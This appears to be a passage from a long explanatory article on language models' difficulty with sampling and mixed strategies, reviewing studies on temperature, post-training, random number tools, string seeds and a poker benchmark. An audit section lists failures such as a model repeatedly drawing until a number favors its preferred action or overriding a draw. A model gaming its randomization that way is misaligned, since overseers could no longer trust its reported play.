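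Reasoning removed nearly all of this variety. Across the eight unequal probabilities, a player who followed the instructions would choose the less likely letter 17 percent of the time. Qwen3.8 chose it in 15 percent of its immediate answers but in none of its 3,840 answers with reasoning. Its average error, measured as the distance from the stated probability, rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. Nemotron chose the less likely letter 1,450 times without reasoning and 46 times with it. Its average error fell from 29.8 to 18.7 points, because always choosing the more likely letter comes closer to the stated probabilities than ignoring them does.

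The commercial models, which Foster tested only with reasoning, did the same. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never chose the less likely letter in 960 replies each, and GPT-6 Luna chose it six times. When the given probability was 50 percent, Luna picked the named letter in 84 percent of its replies. Gemini picked it in 51 percent, which is close to the target only because it averages 35 percent when the prompt listed the named letter first and 67 percent when it came second.

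### Why token sampling does not supply the mix

The software running a language model draws each token (a word or a piece of one) at random from the model's probabilities. If a model told to answer "A" 70 percent of the time and "B" 30 percent gave the two answers those probabilities, the software would produce close to a 70/30 mix over many draws. The models fail because the probabilities they give the answers are much more lopsided than the ones in the instruction.

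Before the draw, a model gives each possible token a score. The gap g between two tokens' scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, in units called nats. Temperature T divides every score, so it shrinks or stretches the gap. If only two answers matter, the less likely one appears with probability

$$P(\text{less likely answer})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,g/T}}$$

For a 70/30 mix, g/T must equal ln(0.7/0.3), which is about 0.85. The table applies the formula to three gaps.

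| Gap in nats | Less likely answer at T = 1 | At T = 2 | Temperature needed for 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 30% | 40% | 1 |
| 6.5 | 0.15% | 3.7% | 7.7 |
| 14 | about 1 in 1.2 million | about 1 in 1,100 | 16.5 |

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. It answered A in all 200 calls. The researchers measured a gap of more than 14 nats between the log-probabilities of A and B. A 70/30 mix would have required a temperature near 17, but OpenAI allows no more than 2.

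Asking GPT-4o to mix made its answer more certain. Without the instruction, the gap between A and B was smaller, at 6.5 nats. The model used the probabilities in the prompt to decide which answer to give rather than how often to give it. When Jang and colleagues swapped the two probabilities, it answered B in all 200 calls.

Even if users could set the temperature to 17, they wouldn't get a useful player, because temperature affects every token in the vocabulary, including those that make no sense as answers. Suppose there are 100,000 of these, each 30 nats below the top answer. At a temperature of 1, their combined probability is about one in a hundred million. At 17, each has about a sixth of the top answer's probability, so together they are far more likely than the two answers combined. In Foster's task, a fifth of Gemma 4's immediate replies were already invalid at a temperature of 2.

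No single temperature would suit every target, either. When the target had five unequal options, Jang and colleagues found a gap of more than 16 nats between the two most likely answers, which should have had probabilities of 40 and 30 percent. Correcting that gap would take a temperature of at least 56.

Raising the temperature helps when the gap is small. Going from 0.25 to 1 cut the average error of Qwen3.8's immediate answers from 17.6 to 9.1 points, but going to 1.25 did not reduce it further. Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter in 23,040 answers to the unequal targets, across all six temperatures Foster kept.

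### How reasoning settles the answer

When a model reasons before answering, the draw of the final token matters even less. By then, the model has usually written several paragraphs that argue for one letter. Foster's prompt asks it to end with the sentence "Therefore, I choose X", and after an argument for A, the probability of A in that sentence is close to 1. The overall probability of answering A is an average over all the pieces of reasoning r that the model might write:

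$$P(A)=\sum_{r}P(r)\,P(A\mid r)$$

If P(A | r) is always close to 0 or 1, then P(A) is the share of reasoning texts that favor A. The software still draws every token of the reasoning at random, so the wording differs from one reply to the next. But if every reasoning text concludes that the more likely letter is the sensible choice, the differences in wording don't change the answer. This fits Yang and Zhang's finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, kept its step-shaped response when they raised the temperature from 1 to the maximum of 2.

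A model could still mix if its reasoning included a random element, such as an imaginary die roll, and many models tried this. Foster searched the replies for phrases reporting the result of an imagined draw and found them in 82 percent of Nemotron's replies and 64 percent of Gemma 4's. Since Gemma 4 never gave the less likely letter when the probabilities were unequal, its imagined draws either always favored the likely letter or had no effect. In 88 percent of its replies, Nemotron wrote that it could not produce a random outcome, as did Qwen3.8 in 68 percent. These are keyword counts, so they measure what the models mentioned, not what determined their choices.

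Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o follow, in words, the procedure that a poker program uses. It had to pick a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B if it was above. GPT-4o followed the rule in all 200 replies, but its "random" numbers clustered around 0.46 and never went above 0.65, so it always answered A.

With five options, GPT-4o's answer matched the number it had generated in only 37.5 percent of replies when the options were meant to be equally likely, and in 20 percent when the target probabilities were unequal. GPT-4o therefore made errors in applying the rule for turning the number into an answer, as well as in generating the number.

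Models have the same trouble when asked to name something at random. Asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78 percent of calls. When Jang and colleagues ruled out 42, it gave 37 in about half of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 all 200 times. GPT-5.4's answers were much more varied. It used 59 of the 100 numbers, and its most common answer, 73, made up only 11 percent of the total, but its answers still failed a test of whether each number was equally likely.

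When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 20 answers in one reply, the proportions almost exactly matched the probabilities it was given. But the order wasn't random. It was nearly the same in every list, and for a fair coin it mostly alternated between heads and tails. When the researchers asked for only one answer, GPT-4o again gave the same one nearly every time.

### The effect of post-training

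A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, which produces a base model. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people want. Several experiments suggest that this second stage, called post-training, makes a model's answers much less varied.

Jang and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions on five target distributions, ranging from a fair coin to five unequal options. They scored 200 answers by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, always answering A gives a distance of 0.30. Even a perfect random number generator would average about 0.04 on these targets, because 200 draws rarely match the probabilities exactly.

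| Model family | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models are also inaccurate, with an average distance from the target about five times that of a random number generator. Each missed both unequal five-way targets by 0.30 or more. Tuning does not make every result worse, since the tuned Llama model missed the 70/30 target by 0.02, while its base model missed by 0.15.

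Some of the difference between base and tuned models in the table could come from the prompts. Base models don't reliably follow bare instructions, so Jang and colleagues showed them three worked examples first, but showed the tuned models none. To rule this out, the researchers kept the prompt the same and applied a quarter of the changes that tuning had made to a model's weights, then half, and so on. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose steadily from 0.20 with none of the changes to 0.46 with all of them, and reached 0.52 with 125 percent of them.

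The effect builds up across the training stages of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage. The distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on people's preferences between answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for answers that a program can check. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures don't show how much any stage would raise the distance alone. By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code and other text, but not on following instructions, scored 0.17, slightly better than its base.

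One plausible reason is that post-training mostly rewards single good answers. Suppose answer A has a 70 percent chance of being right and answer B has a 30 percent chance. A model that always answers A will be right 70 percent of the time, while one that draws its answer with those probabilities will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the model toward always giving the likelier answer.

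Yang and Zhang suspect that tuned models do worse than their base models because of reinforcement learning on questions with a single correct answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral reports only training on example answers for its tuned model, which also did much worse than its base. In OLMo-2, the distance also grew before reinforcement learning began.

The models in all these pairs are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Jang and colleagues also tested five other tuned models, including much larger ones, but had no base versions to compare them with. GPT-5.4 was the least rigid, giving the more likely answer in 77 percent of calls when the target was 70 percent. But it missed by 0.50 on a target with most of the probability on two of five options. The claim in the paper's title that tuned models cannot sample is therefore a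 little too strong.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They compared each base model with four tuned versions, collecting 1,500 random whole numbers between 0 and 10 from each model. The tuned models strongly favored 7. The base models' answers were much more even, but 7 was still their most common answer, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference. The larger models did worse than the smaller ones in every case, which suggests that size alone won't fix the problem.

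### When a model can see its earlier choices

In the tests so far, each request started a new conversation, so a model could not detect that it was repeating the same answer. Foster therefore had each model make ten decisions in a row, with a record of its previous choices in the prompt. When the given probability was 50 percent, this brought five of the six models to within five percentage points of an even split.

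These five models did this by alternating, switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, whereas a fair coin changes sides on half of its tosses. An opponent could therefore predict most of their choices by expecting a switch each time. Nemotron, the exception, switched in only 41 percent of decisions and still chose the named letter 65 percent of the time.

The totals were also too regular. Ten fair draws can come out in 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely ways, of which 252 contain five of each letter:

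$$\frac{252}{1024}\approx 0.246,\qquad 48\times 0.246\approx 11.8$$

Ten fair draws between two options split five-five about a quarter of the time, so about 12 of a model's 48 sequences should have split evenly. Gemma 4 split evenly in all 48, and Qwen3.8 did so in 46. The chance that fair draws would split evenly in all 48 sequences is less than one in 10^29.

When the stated probability was one third, alternating between the letters could not give the right share. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 instead usually chose the less likely letter a fixed number of times. Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41, compared with about 12 for random draws. An opponent who had seen that letter three times could therefore be fairly sure of every remaining choice in the sequence. Both models also almost never began a sequence with the less likely letter.

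The other four models barely used the record at unequal probabilities. Haiku, for example, chose the less likely letter in 5 of 960 decisions, when it should have done so about 166 times. Across all the unequal targets, even Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose it only about half as often as they should have.

Yang and Zhang found similar corrections when they asked for several answers in one reply. When p was 49 percent and the model gave two answers, the first was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". With ten answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall average came close to p, but the first answer still followed the step. The number of "1"s per reply also varied too little. When p is 15 percent, ten independent draws contain exactly one "1" about 35 percent of the time and three or more about 18 percent. Most models gave exactly one "1" in the great majority of replies, while Qwen 3 gave none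 in nearly all of its replies.

West and Potts found the same excess of order when models listed ten random numbers between 0 and 10. Tuned models usually repeated no number, which happens in only about 1 in 650 random lists. Lists from the base models most often had three repeats, as random ones do. Avoiding repeats evens out how often each number appears overall, and three of the four larger tuned models beat their base model on that measure even though their lists were more predictable. People also tend to avoid repeats when they try to be random.

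### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a model has to find the probabilities itself, but they are so well known that the game mainly tests whether it can draw from them. In an early example from 2024, researchers found that GPT-4 stated the correct probabilities and then played Rock in 67 of 100 separate rounds.

Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, extended the test to 20 models, the newest from early 2025. They had each model play 100 separate games, telling it to reason about the equilibrium and then pick a move. All 20 correctly gave each move a probability of one third. The total variation distance between this mix and their actual moves ranged from 0.107 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.667 for Qwen2.5-Max, the highest possible distance, which results from making the same move every time. Truly random draws would average about 0.06 over 100 games.

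Word frequency alone doesn't explain the skew. Most models favored Rock, even though "Paper" is the most common of the three words in the large text collections that Guo and colleagues checked. The researchers then replaced the move names with meaningless ten-letter strings, which removed any associations with the words, but the models' choices were still far from even.

The order of the moves in the prompt explained part of the skew. Qwen2.5-Max usually chose the middle move. GPT-4.5 tended to choose the move that beats the first one listed, so it played Paper about 70 percent of the time when the list began with Rock, and Rock about 75 percent when the list began with Scissors. However, 11 of the 20 models favored Rock in every order, so no single bias explains every model's skew.

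West and Potts measured how much such habits hurt a model against an opponent that knows its probabilities. Before each round, their program read the probabilities the model gave to rock, paper and scissors, and played the move that beats the most likely one. It did not know which move the model would draw. Each model played 500 games of ten rounds and could see the earlier rounds of the current game.

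A model that chose evenly at random among rock, paper and scissors would break even on average, whatever the program did. If a model instead plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the program always plays paper, so the model loses half the rounds, ties a quarter and wins a quarter. The smaller base model came very close to this, losing 48 percent of rounds, tying 26 percent and winning 26 percent.

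In a second game, the model picked one of seven hiding places and the program searched the most likely one. A perfectly random player would escape six times out of seven. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Even random mix | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model, 8B | −21.6 | 33.8 |
| Four tuned models, 8B | −40.1 to −25.4 | −55.2 to −13.0 |
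| Base model, 70B | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Four tuned models, 70B | −50.1 to −21.3 | −38.0 to 6.2 |

The base models did best in both games at both sizes, although they too fell well short of an even mix. In hide-and-seek, seven of the eight tuned models were caught more than half the time, even though they had seven places to choose from.

The tuned models also became more predictable at certain moments. In some rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the larger Llama-Instruct model put almost all its probability on one move. West and Potts found that every tuned model favored its most likely move more strongly after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

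## Giving a language model an outside source of randomness

Ordinary software generates good random numbers with little computation, so a language model may not need to make its own draw. The model and the software around it still have to choose the probabilities, draw a number and turn it into an action. Researchers have tried several ways of dividing this work between them.

### One decision from start to finish

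In Foster's game, suppose the base prize is $100, k is 8, and the model plays Column. Row earns $800 in Top-Left, $200 in Bottom-Right and $100 in the other two cells. Row's payoffs set Column's equilibrium probability of Left at 1/k, which is 1/8 here.

Column then decides to play Left if a random number is below 0.125 and Right otherwise. The software draws the number only after Column has set this rule. The number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is below 0.125 one time in eight. If the number is 0.071, Column plays Left.

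A player who rejects every draw like this one because Right has the larger weight will always play Right, which is a pure strategy.

The same method works for any number of actions. To play Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent, a player can choose Rock if the random number is below 0.4, Paper if it is at least 0.4 but below 0.8, and Scissors if it is 0.8 or above.

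### A random number tool

Foster gave the six models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. In the prompt, Foster told them that they could use it if they found it useful, ask for up to four numbers per decision, and decide for themselves what to do with the results. The tool supplied no probabilities or thresholds.

When the prompt stated the probabilities, every model called the tool for a number in more than 99 percent of its decisions. The average error fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between about 1 and 3. Perfect draws would do no better, because chance alone would produce an average error of 2.5 points for the commercial models and 1.3 for the open-weight models, which made more decisions. At the unequal probabilities, Gemma 4 had never chosen the less likely letter without the tool, but with it chose that letter 663 times in 3,840 decisions, where perfect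 draws would average 666.

In the game, where the models had to find the probabilities themselves, the tool helped some much more than others. The errors below are average distances, in percentage points, from the stated or equilibrium probabilities.

| Model | Error on stated probabilities, without and with tool | Error in the game, without and with tool | Decisions with a draw, k = 2 | Decisions with a draw, k = 4 and 8 |
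|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 16.8 → 2.1 | 17.3 → 2.2 | 99% | 99% |
| Luna | 18.7 → 2.7 | 19.5 → 4.8 | 99% | 85% |
| Gemini | 15.5 → 3.0 | 17.1 → 12.0 | 100% | 62% |
| Nemotron | 18.7 → 1.0 | 25.2 → 5.4 | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 → 1.4 | 22.2 → 8.5 | 96% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 → 0.9 | 18.5 → 19.1 | 98% | 7% |

Haiku used the tool almost every time, and its play was about as close to equilibrium as perfect play would be in a sample of that size. When it played Row and k was 8, it chose Top 55 percent of the time, down from 95 percent without the tool. Gemma 4 used the tool when k was 2 but hardly ever at the higher values, and it still chose Top 99 percent of the time when k was 8.

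According to Foster, the models that stopped drawing random numbers did so as their own prize rose. The rising prize can't be the whole explanation, because these models also drew less often when playing as Column, whose prizes never change. Gemini drew in all 360 of its Column decisions at k = 2, but in 287 at k = 4 and 135 at k = 8. Perhaps the models draw mainly when they have found no argument for either action. In their replies at k = 2, they often described the choice as arbitrary, whereas at higher values they usually gave reasons for one action.

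A model that requests a random number can still play the wrong mix. As Column with k = 8, Nemotron requested one in 94 percent of its decisions but played Left 31 percent of the time instead of 12.5 percent. An opponent could therefore still exploit most of the models.

Foster's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the random number itself, because offering the tool also added a paragraph to the prompt and let the model continue reasoning after it received the number. Comparing decisions with and without a draw doesn't isolate the effect either, because the model chose when to use the tool.

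A tool call adds at least one more exchange between the model and the software, and that exchange can fail. In Nemotron's first run, only 85.5 percent of replies were valid. Most of the invalid replies ran past the length limit or put the request for a number in a format the software didn't recognize. Foster doubled the limit, accepted more formats and restarted the run.

### Letting the model write a program

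A model that can run code can write a program to make the draw. An early test of this idea, *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024), used Mistral v0.3 and a small version of Llama 3. The two models gave similar results, and the paper reports those for Mistral.

Mistral correctly described the equilibrium of matching pennies, but in 1,000 trials it played heads 78 percent of the time. When instructed to play the equilibrium, it played heads 82 percent of the time. In rock-paper-scissors, it split its choices almost evenly between rock and scissors and never played paper. When instructed to play the equilibrium, it chose scissors 75 percent of the time.

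Silva then asked the model to make its choice in Python. For both games, the model wrote a short program that used Python's random number generator to give every action the same probability. Running the program would produce the correct mix, but Silva shows only the code and doesn't count the actions it produced.

The programs were wrong when the payoffs changed. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, Paper won two dollars from Rock, while the other winning moves still earned one. The equilibrium is to play Rock and Paper each a quarter of the time and Scissors half the time. Mistral again gave each move a probability of one third. An opponent who noticed could always play Paper, winning two dollars in a third of the rounds and losing one in another third, for an average gain of 33 cents per round.

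In a changed version of matching pennies, the model's opponent won 7 points instead of 1 when both played heads. The model should have played heads one time in five, but its program played heads half the time. The model's average score would still be zero, because its payoffs had not changed. But its opponent could average 3 points by always playing heads, compared with 0.6 in equilibrium.

Running code lets a model draw actions at random, however many there are. A program could also calculate the equilibrium from the payoffs, but Mistral's programs drew from the familiar mix without checking whether it still applied after the payoffs changed. Mistral is far weaker than current models, so these mistakes are weak evidence of what newer models would write.

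### Letting ordinary software do the drawing

A model that has a tool or program for drawing random numbers can still fail to use it or ignore the result. To prevent this, the user can ask the model only for probabilities, such as "Left 0.125, Right 0.875". The software checks that they add up to 1, draws a number and plays the corresponding action, without passing the draw to the model.

In tests by Jang and colleagues, the probabilities GPT-4o stated had an average total variation distance of 0.03 from five target distributions. The distance was at least 0.43 for all eight prompts that asked for one answer at a time. But the prompts included the targets, so GPT-4o had little to work out. When it had to estimate how people had answered 100 survey questions, its stated distributions were off by an average of 0.22. A model that chooses the wrong mix of moves can therefore play badly even if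 software samples from that mix perfectly.

A model could also give a single action all the probability, since models in the game usually produced arguments for one action even after working out the equilibrium. The software would then play that action every time. If the right mix is already known, Foster recommends giving it to the model along with the random number tool.

Another way is to ask for many answers in one reply and have software pick one of them at random. If 14 of 20 answers are A, the software plays A with probability 70 percent. GPT-4o's lists of 20 had nearly the right proportions, and their predictable order doesn't matter when the software picks a random position. Taking the first answer would not work, because models tend to start their lists with the more likely option.

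A list takes more text than a pair of probabilities and is less exact. With 20 answers, for example, a model can represent 10 or 15 percent but not the 12.5 percent that Column needs. The software has to make a random draw either way, so it is usually simpler for the model to state the probabilities.

### Making a choice from a random-looking string

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) proposes a method for users who can change only the prompt, and it needs no outside tool. The user prompts the model to write a complicated random string, use the whole string to make its choice, and then give its answer. The randomness comes from the software that draws each token of the reply, so the model must assign reasonable probability to several continuations of the string.

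The prompt doesn't include a method for turning the string into a choice, but the models mostly used one of two. The simpler one adds up the numerical codes that computers use for the characters and takes the remainder after division. Suppose the string is "k7Qz", with codes 107, 55, 81 and 122. The sum is 365, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 8. If Column plays Left only when the remainder is 0, it plays Right here. For unequal probabilities, the models often used a rolling hash, which also multiplies each code by a number that depends on its position.

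Adding up many characters reduces the bias in each one. Suppose a model picks between two actions according to whether the sum is odd or even, and each character has a 70 percent chance of an odd code. With one character, the split is 70/30. With four independent characters, the sum is odd 48.7 percent of the time. For a prime number M of equally likely actions, Misaki and Akiba prove that

$$d\le\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n}2d_i$$

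Here n is the number of characters, d is the distance between the resulting mix and an even one, and $d_i$ is the same distance if the model used only character i. When every $d_i$ is below one half by some margin, the bound shrinks toward zero as the string grows. This proof assumes the characters are independent, which they aren't when a model writes them one after another. A second proof allows each character to depend on the earlier ones, as long as none is too predictable and the model uses a suitable randomly chosen hash function.

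The researchers tested five models, asking each for 100 separate answers and repeating the test ten times. The table gives the average total variation distance for two of the five tasks. The first task had two options, with target probabilities of 30 and 70 percent. The second had nine options, with one at 36 percent and the rest at 8 percent each.

| Model | 30/70, ordinary prompt | 30/70, with string | Nine options, ordinary prompt | Nine options, with string |
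|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |
| Random number generator | 0.040 | – | 0.128 | – |

QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which write long chains of reasoning, did about as well as a random number generator. GPT-4o improved a great deal but remained well short of one.

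GPT-4o's improvement is surprising because the model had failed when Jang and colleagues asked it to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and apply a threshold. A likely reason is that the model's preference for certain numbers directly biases a single pick, while summing many characters dilutes its preference for any one of them.

The method depends on correct arithmetic, so a longer string isn't always better. On the nine-option task, DeepSeek-R1's distance was 0.446 with 8 characters, 0.141 when the prompt asked for 24, and 0.264 when it asked for 128. Misaki and Akiba attribute the increase at 128 to calculation errors.

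The string can make weak models worse. For a fair coin, it increased Qwen3-1.7B's error about fivefold on another measure of distance, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. But a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 trained specifically for reasoning improved on all five tasks, so size isn't the only factor.

QwQ-32B also did slightly worse on a fair coin with the string than without it. In 1,000 replies, 947 of its strings began with the digit 7. That didn't matter when it used the whole string, but in 50 replies it used only the first character. In 45 of those 50, the first character was 7, and the result was tails 43 times and heads twice.

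The researchers also tried the method in rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. Each match lasted 100 games, and the programs could see every earlier move, but the model could not. With the string, the model's average score stayed near zero, as it would if the model chose each move at random with equal probability. It scored lower when prompted to play the equilibrium without a string, and it lost consistently when prompted to choose freely.

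Varying the wording of the prompt and shuffling the order of the options worked best among the other methods tested on DeepSeek-R1. This worked well when the options were meant to be equally likely but less well otherwise. If a model always takes the first option, shuffling two options gives a 50/50 mix but can't produce 30/70. Adding a fresh random string from ordinary software to the prompt also helped, though less than a string the model generated itself when the target probabilities were unequal.

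Misaki and Akiba compared their method with a random number tool only on open-ended tasks, such as inventing names or stories. The tool produced less varied answers overall, partly because DeepSeek-R1 often called it incorrectly. These errors may matter less now, since most of Foster's newer models had little trouble calling a tool.

### Training a model to match probabilities

Better training might remove the need for these workarounds. Jang and colleagues suggest that when an instruction gives probabilities, training should reward a model for matching them instead of for giving one preferred answer. The reward would have to depend on a group of answers, because the proportions can't be judged from a single one. They did not run any experiments with this kind of training. They also recommend testing models with repeated requests.

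### Failures that a log can reveal

A player with a good random number generator can still end up with a predictable or unsuitable strategy. To find out why, an auditor needs a log of the payoffs, the probabilities, the rule for turning a random number into an action, every number drawn and the action taken, with the time of each step.

| Failure | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|
| Wrong mix | Against the recorded probabilities, one of the opponent's equilibrium actions earns more than another |
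| Tool not called | The model chose an action without any draw |
| Repeated draws until one supports a favored action | Several numbers for one decision, with the action based on the last |
| Draw overridden | The rule and the number give one action, but the model plays another |
| Draw visible to the opponent | The opponent had access to the number before moving, or the opponent's moves follow the draws |

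Testing the random numbers won't reveal a wrong mix, because the numbers can be random even when the threshold is wrong. The auditor has to recalculate the probabilities from the payoffs. In Silva's changed games, the mistake is visible in the program, which gives every action the same chance.

Repeated draws can distort a mix even if every number is random. Suppose a model should play Top half the time, but keeps requesting numbers until one gives Top. If it is allowed four draws, it will play Top 15 times out of 16. Foster found little sign of this. Only Qwen3.8 and Nemotron ever requested a second number, Qwen3.8 in 30 of its 12,960 valid decisions and Nemotron in 17 of its 12,960. Software can prevent repeated draws by allowing only one per decision.

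It is harder to tell whether a model overrode a draw if the log doesn't include the rule for turning numbers into moves. Playing as Column with k at 4 or 8, Gemini drew a random number in 422 of 720 decisions. With the correct thresholds, those draws should have led to Left about 89 times, but Gemini played Left only 14 times in all 720 decisions. It must have used different thresholds or ignored many of the numbers, and the totals don't show which.

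It also matters when the model chooses its rule for turning the random number into a letter. To choose a letter with probability p, a model can pick it when the number is below p, or when the number is at least 1 − p. Either rule is correct if the model settles on it in advance. But when p is one half, a model that waits until it has seen the number can justify either letter. Gemma 4 used the second rule in 201 of 480 decisions at 50 percent, but in only 31 of 3,840 at other probabilities. At 50 percent, it still chose each letter close to half the time overall, so there is no clear sign that it was steering the result.

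For Gemma 4 and Nemotron, the software also deleted the model's earlier reasoning after each draw and kept only the visible text. A model that had chosen a threshold in its reasoning might therefore have to choose it again after seeing the number. A safer tool would require the model's probabilities first and then return an action instead of a number.

The draw must also stay secret until the opponent has moved. A string in the model's reply could give the action away if the opponent can read the reply as the model writes it. Anyone who knows a random number generator's seed and method can also calculate its numbers in advance. Foster generated every number from a stored seed so that auditors could reproduce it, and never showed the seeds to the models. In a live match, the player would have to keep both the seed and the log private until the game was over.

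## Language models at the poker table

Researchers can compare language models directly with equilibrium programs by having them play each other at heads-up no-limit hold'em, the two-player game in which Libratus beat professionals. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had more than a dozen language models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates equilibrium play and, like Libratus, calculates its strategy during the hand.

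Both players started each hand with 200 big blinds. The prompt gave the model its cards, the shared cards, the betting so far and the legal actions. The model replied with an action, an amount if it was betting, and a sentence or two of reasoning. It had no tools, so it could not call a random number generator.

All four researchers work for GTO Wizard, which sells a poker solver (a program that computes approximate equilibrium strategies), so they have a commercial interest in presenting their program as the standard. They describe the program's exploitability as close to zero but give no figure for the full game.

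### What the models lost

The table gives some of the results as of March 2026, adjusted for luck.

| Player | Result (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Program that always folds | −64.6 | 1.7 |
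| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| Program that acts at random | −284.9 | 15.1 |
| Program that always bets everything | −380.6 | 2.2 |

The top three models are too close to rank. All three did far better than GPT-4, which lost more than twice as much as a program that folds every hand. GPT-4 came out less than three years before GPT-5.3.

A player who gave up every forced bet would lose 75 bb/100. The folding program lost a little less, probably because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds first and gives up its own forced bet. A loss of 16 bb/100 is heavy, since Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's usual win rate at around 5 bb/100.

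The best language models, which nobody had trained specifically for poker, lost about as much as Slumbot, the program that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018. Slumbot lost 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI over 150,000 hands in 2022.

Without the adjustment for luck, GPT-5.4 would have looked like a winner. It finished the match ahead by 29 bb/100 in actual chips. The adjustment is AIVAT, the method that Brown and Sandholm used for Pluribus. It first averages over all the hands that GTO Wizard AI could have held, instead of counting only the one it did hold, which reduces GPT-5.4's result to 5.52 bb/100. It then subtracts 9.59 for lucky cards and 13.77 for lucky random choices by the opponent:

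$$5.52-9.59-13.77=-17.84$$

According to Provost and colleagues, AIVAT gives the same precision with a tenth as many hands. Needing fewer hands saves money, as GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands alone cost $1,915.

### Misread cards and revealing raises

Some of the models' mistakes came from misreading the cards rather than from poor strategy. GPT-5.3 misread about 2 percent of its hands, mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, or the reverse. The difference affects a hand's value, because two cards of the same suit are more likely to become a flush.

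The notation may partly explain why models mistake unsuited hands for suited ones. The prompt writes the queen of diamonds and nine of spades as "Qd9s", while poker players write "Q9s" for a queen and nine of the same suit. In all five examples that Provost and colleagues print, the model's second card was a spade, so the hand's notation ended in "s". Older models made stranger errors. With three fives among the shared cards, GPT-4 wrote that both players had five of a kind, which is impossible with four fives in the deck.

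Other mistakes involve the range, the set of hands a player could hold given the betting so far. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its best hands and called with almost all the others. An opponent who knew this could fold most hands to the second raise. GTO Wizard AI raises again with some weaker hands too, for the same reason that a player in Basic Endgame has to bluff.

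Provost and colleagues conclude that the models seem to look for the best action for the hand they hold, without considering what other hands they might have. The models also mixed their actions much less than GTO Wizard AI did, and the researchers consider them "likely highly exploitable due to their deterministic decision-making".

That is plausible given the experiments on smaller games, but they did not measure exploitability or state how many decisions their charts of the opening strategies are based on. If the charts use only the match hands, each particular hand of one suit came up about seven or eight times in the position that opens the betting, which is too few to reveal an action that a model takes one time in ten.

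### Why an equilibrium opponent does not punish predictability

A model's loss in this benchmark is very weak evidence of whether it mixes. The indifference condition implies that a player loses no expected value by always picking the same action from an equilibrium mix, as long as her opponent keeps playing the equilibrium strategy.

Suppose a player faces one decision against a fixed equilibrium opponent. Let Q(a) be what action a earns, V the most that any action earns, and π(a) the probability that the player takes action a. Her average loss is

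$$\text{loss}=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\bigl[V-Q(a)\bigr]$$

Every action in the equilibrium mix has Q(a) = V, so it adds nothing to the sum, whatever its probability. The loss comes only from actions worse than the best one available.

Basic Endgame shows how large an error this can hide. The table uses the earlier example, in which the bettor's hand wins one time in four and the pot and the bet are 100 dollars each. It compares a fixed equilibrium opponent with one who works out the bettor's strategy and plays a best response.

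| How often she bluffs with a losing hand | Average against the fixed opponent | Average against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $37.50 | $25.00 |
| One time in six | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Always | $37.50 | −$25.00 |

All three players would get the same score against the fixed opponent, even though one of them loses money as soon as the opponent adapts.

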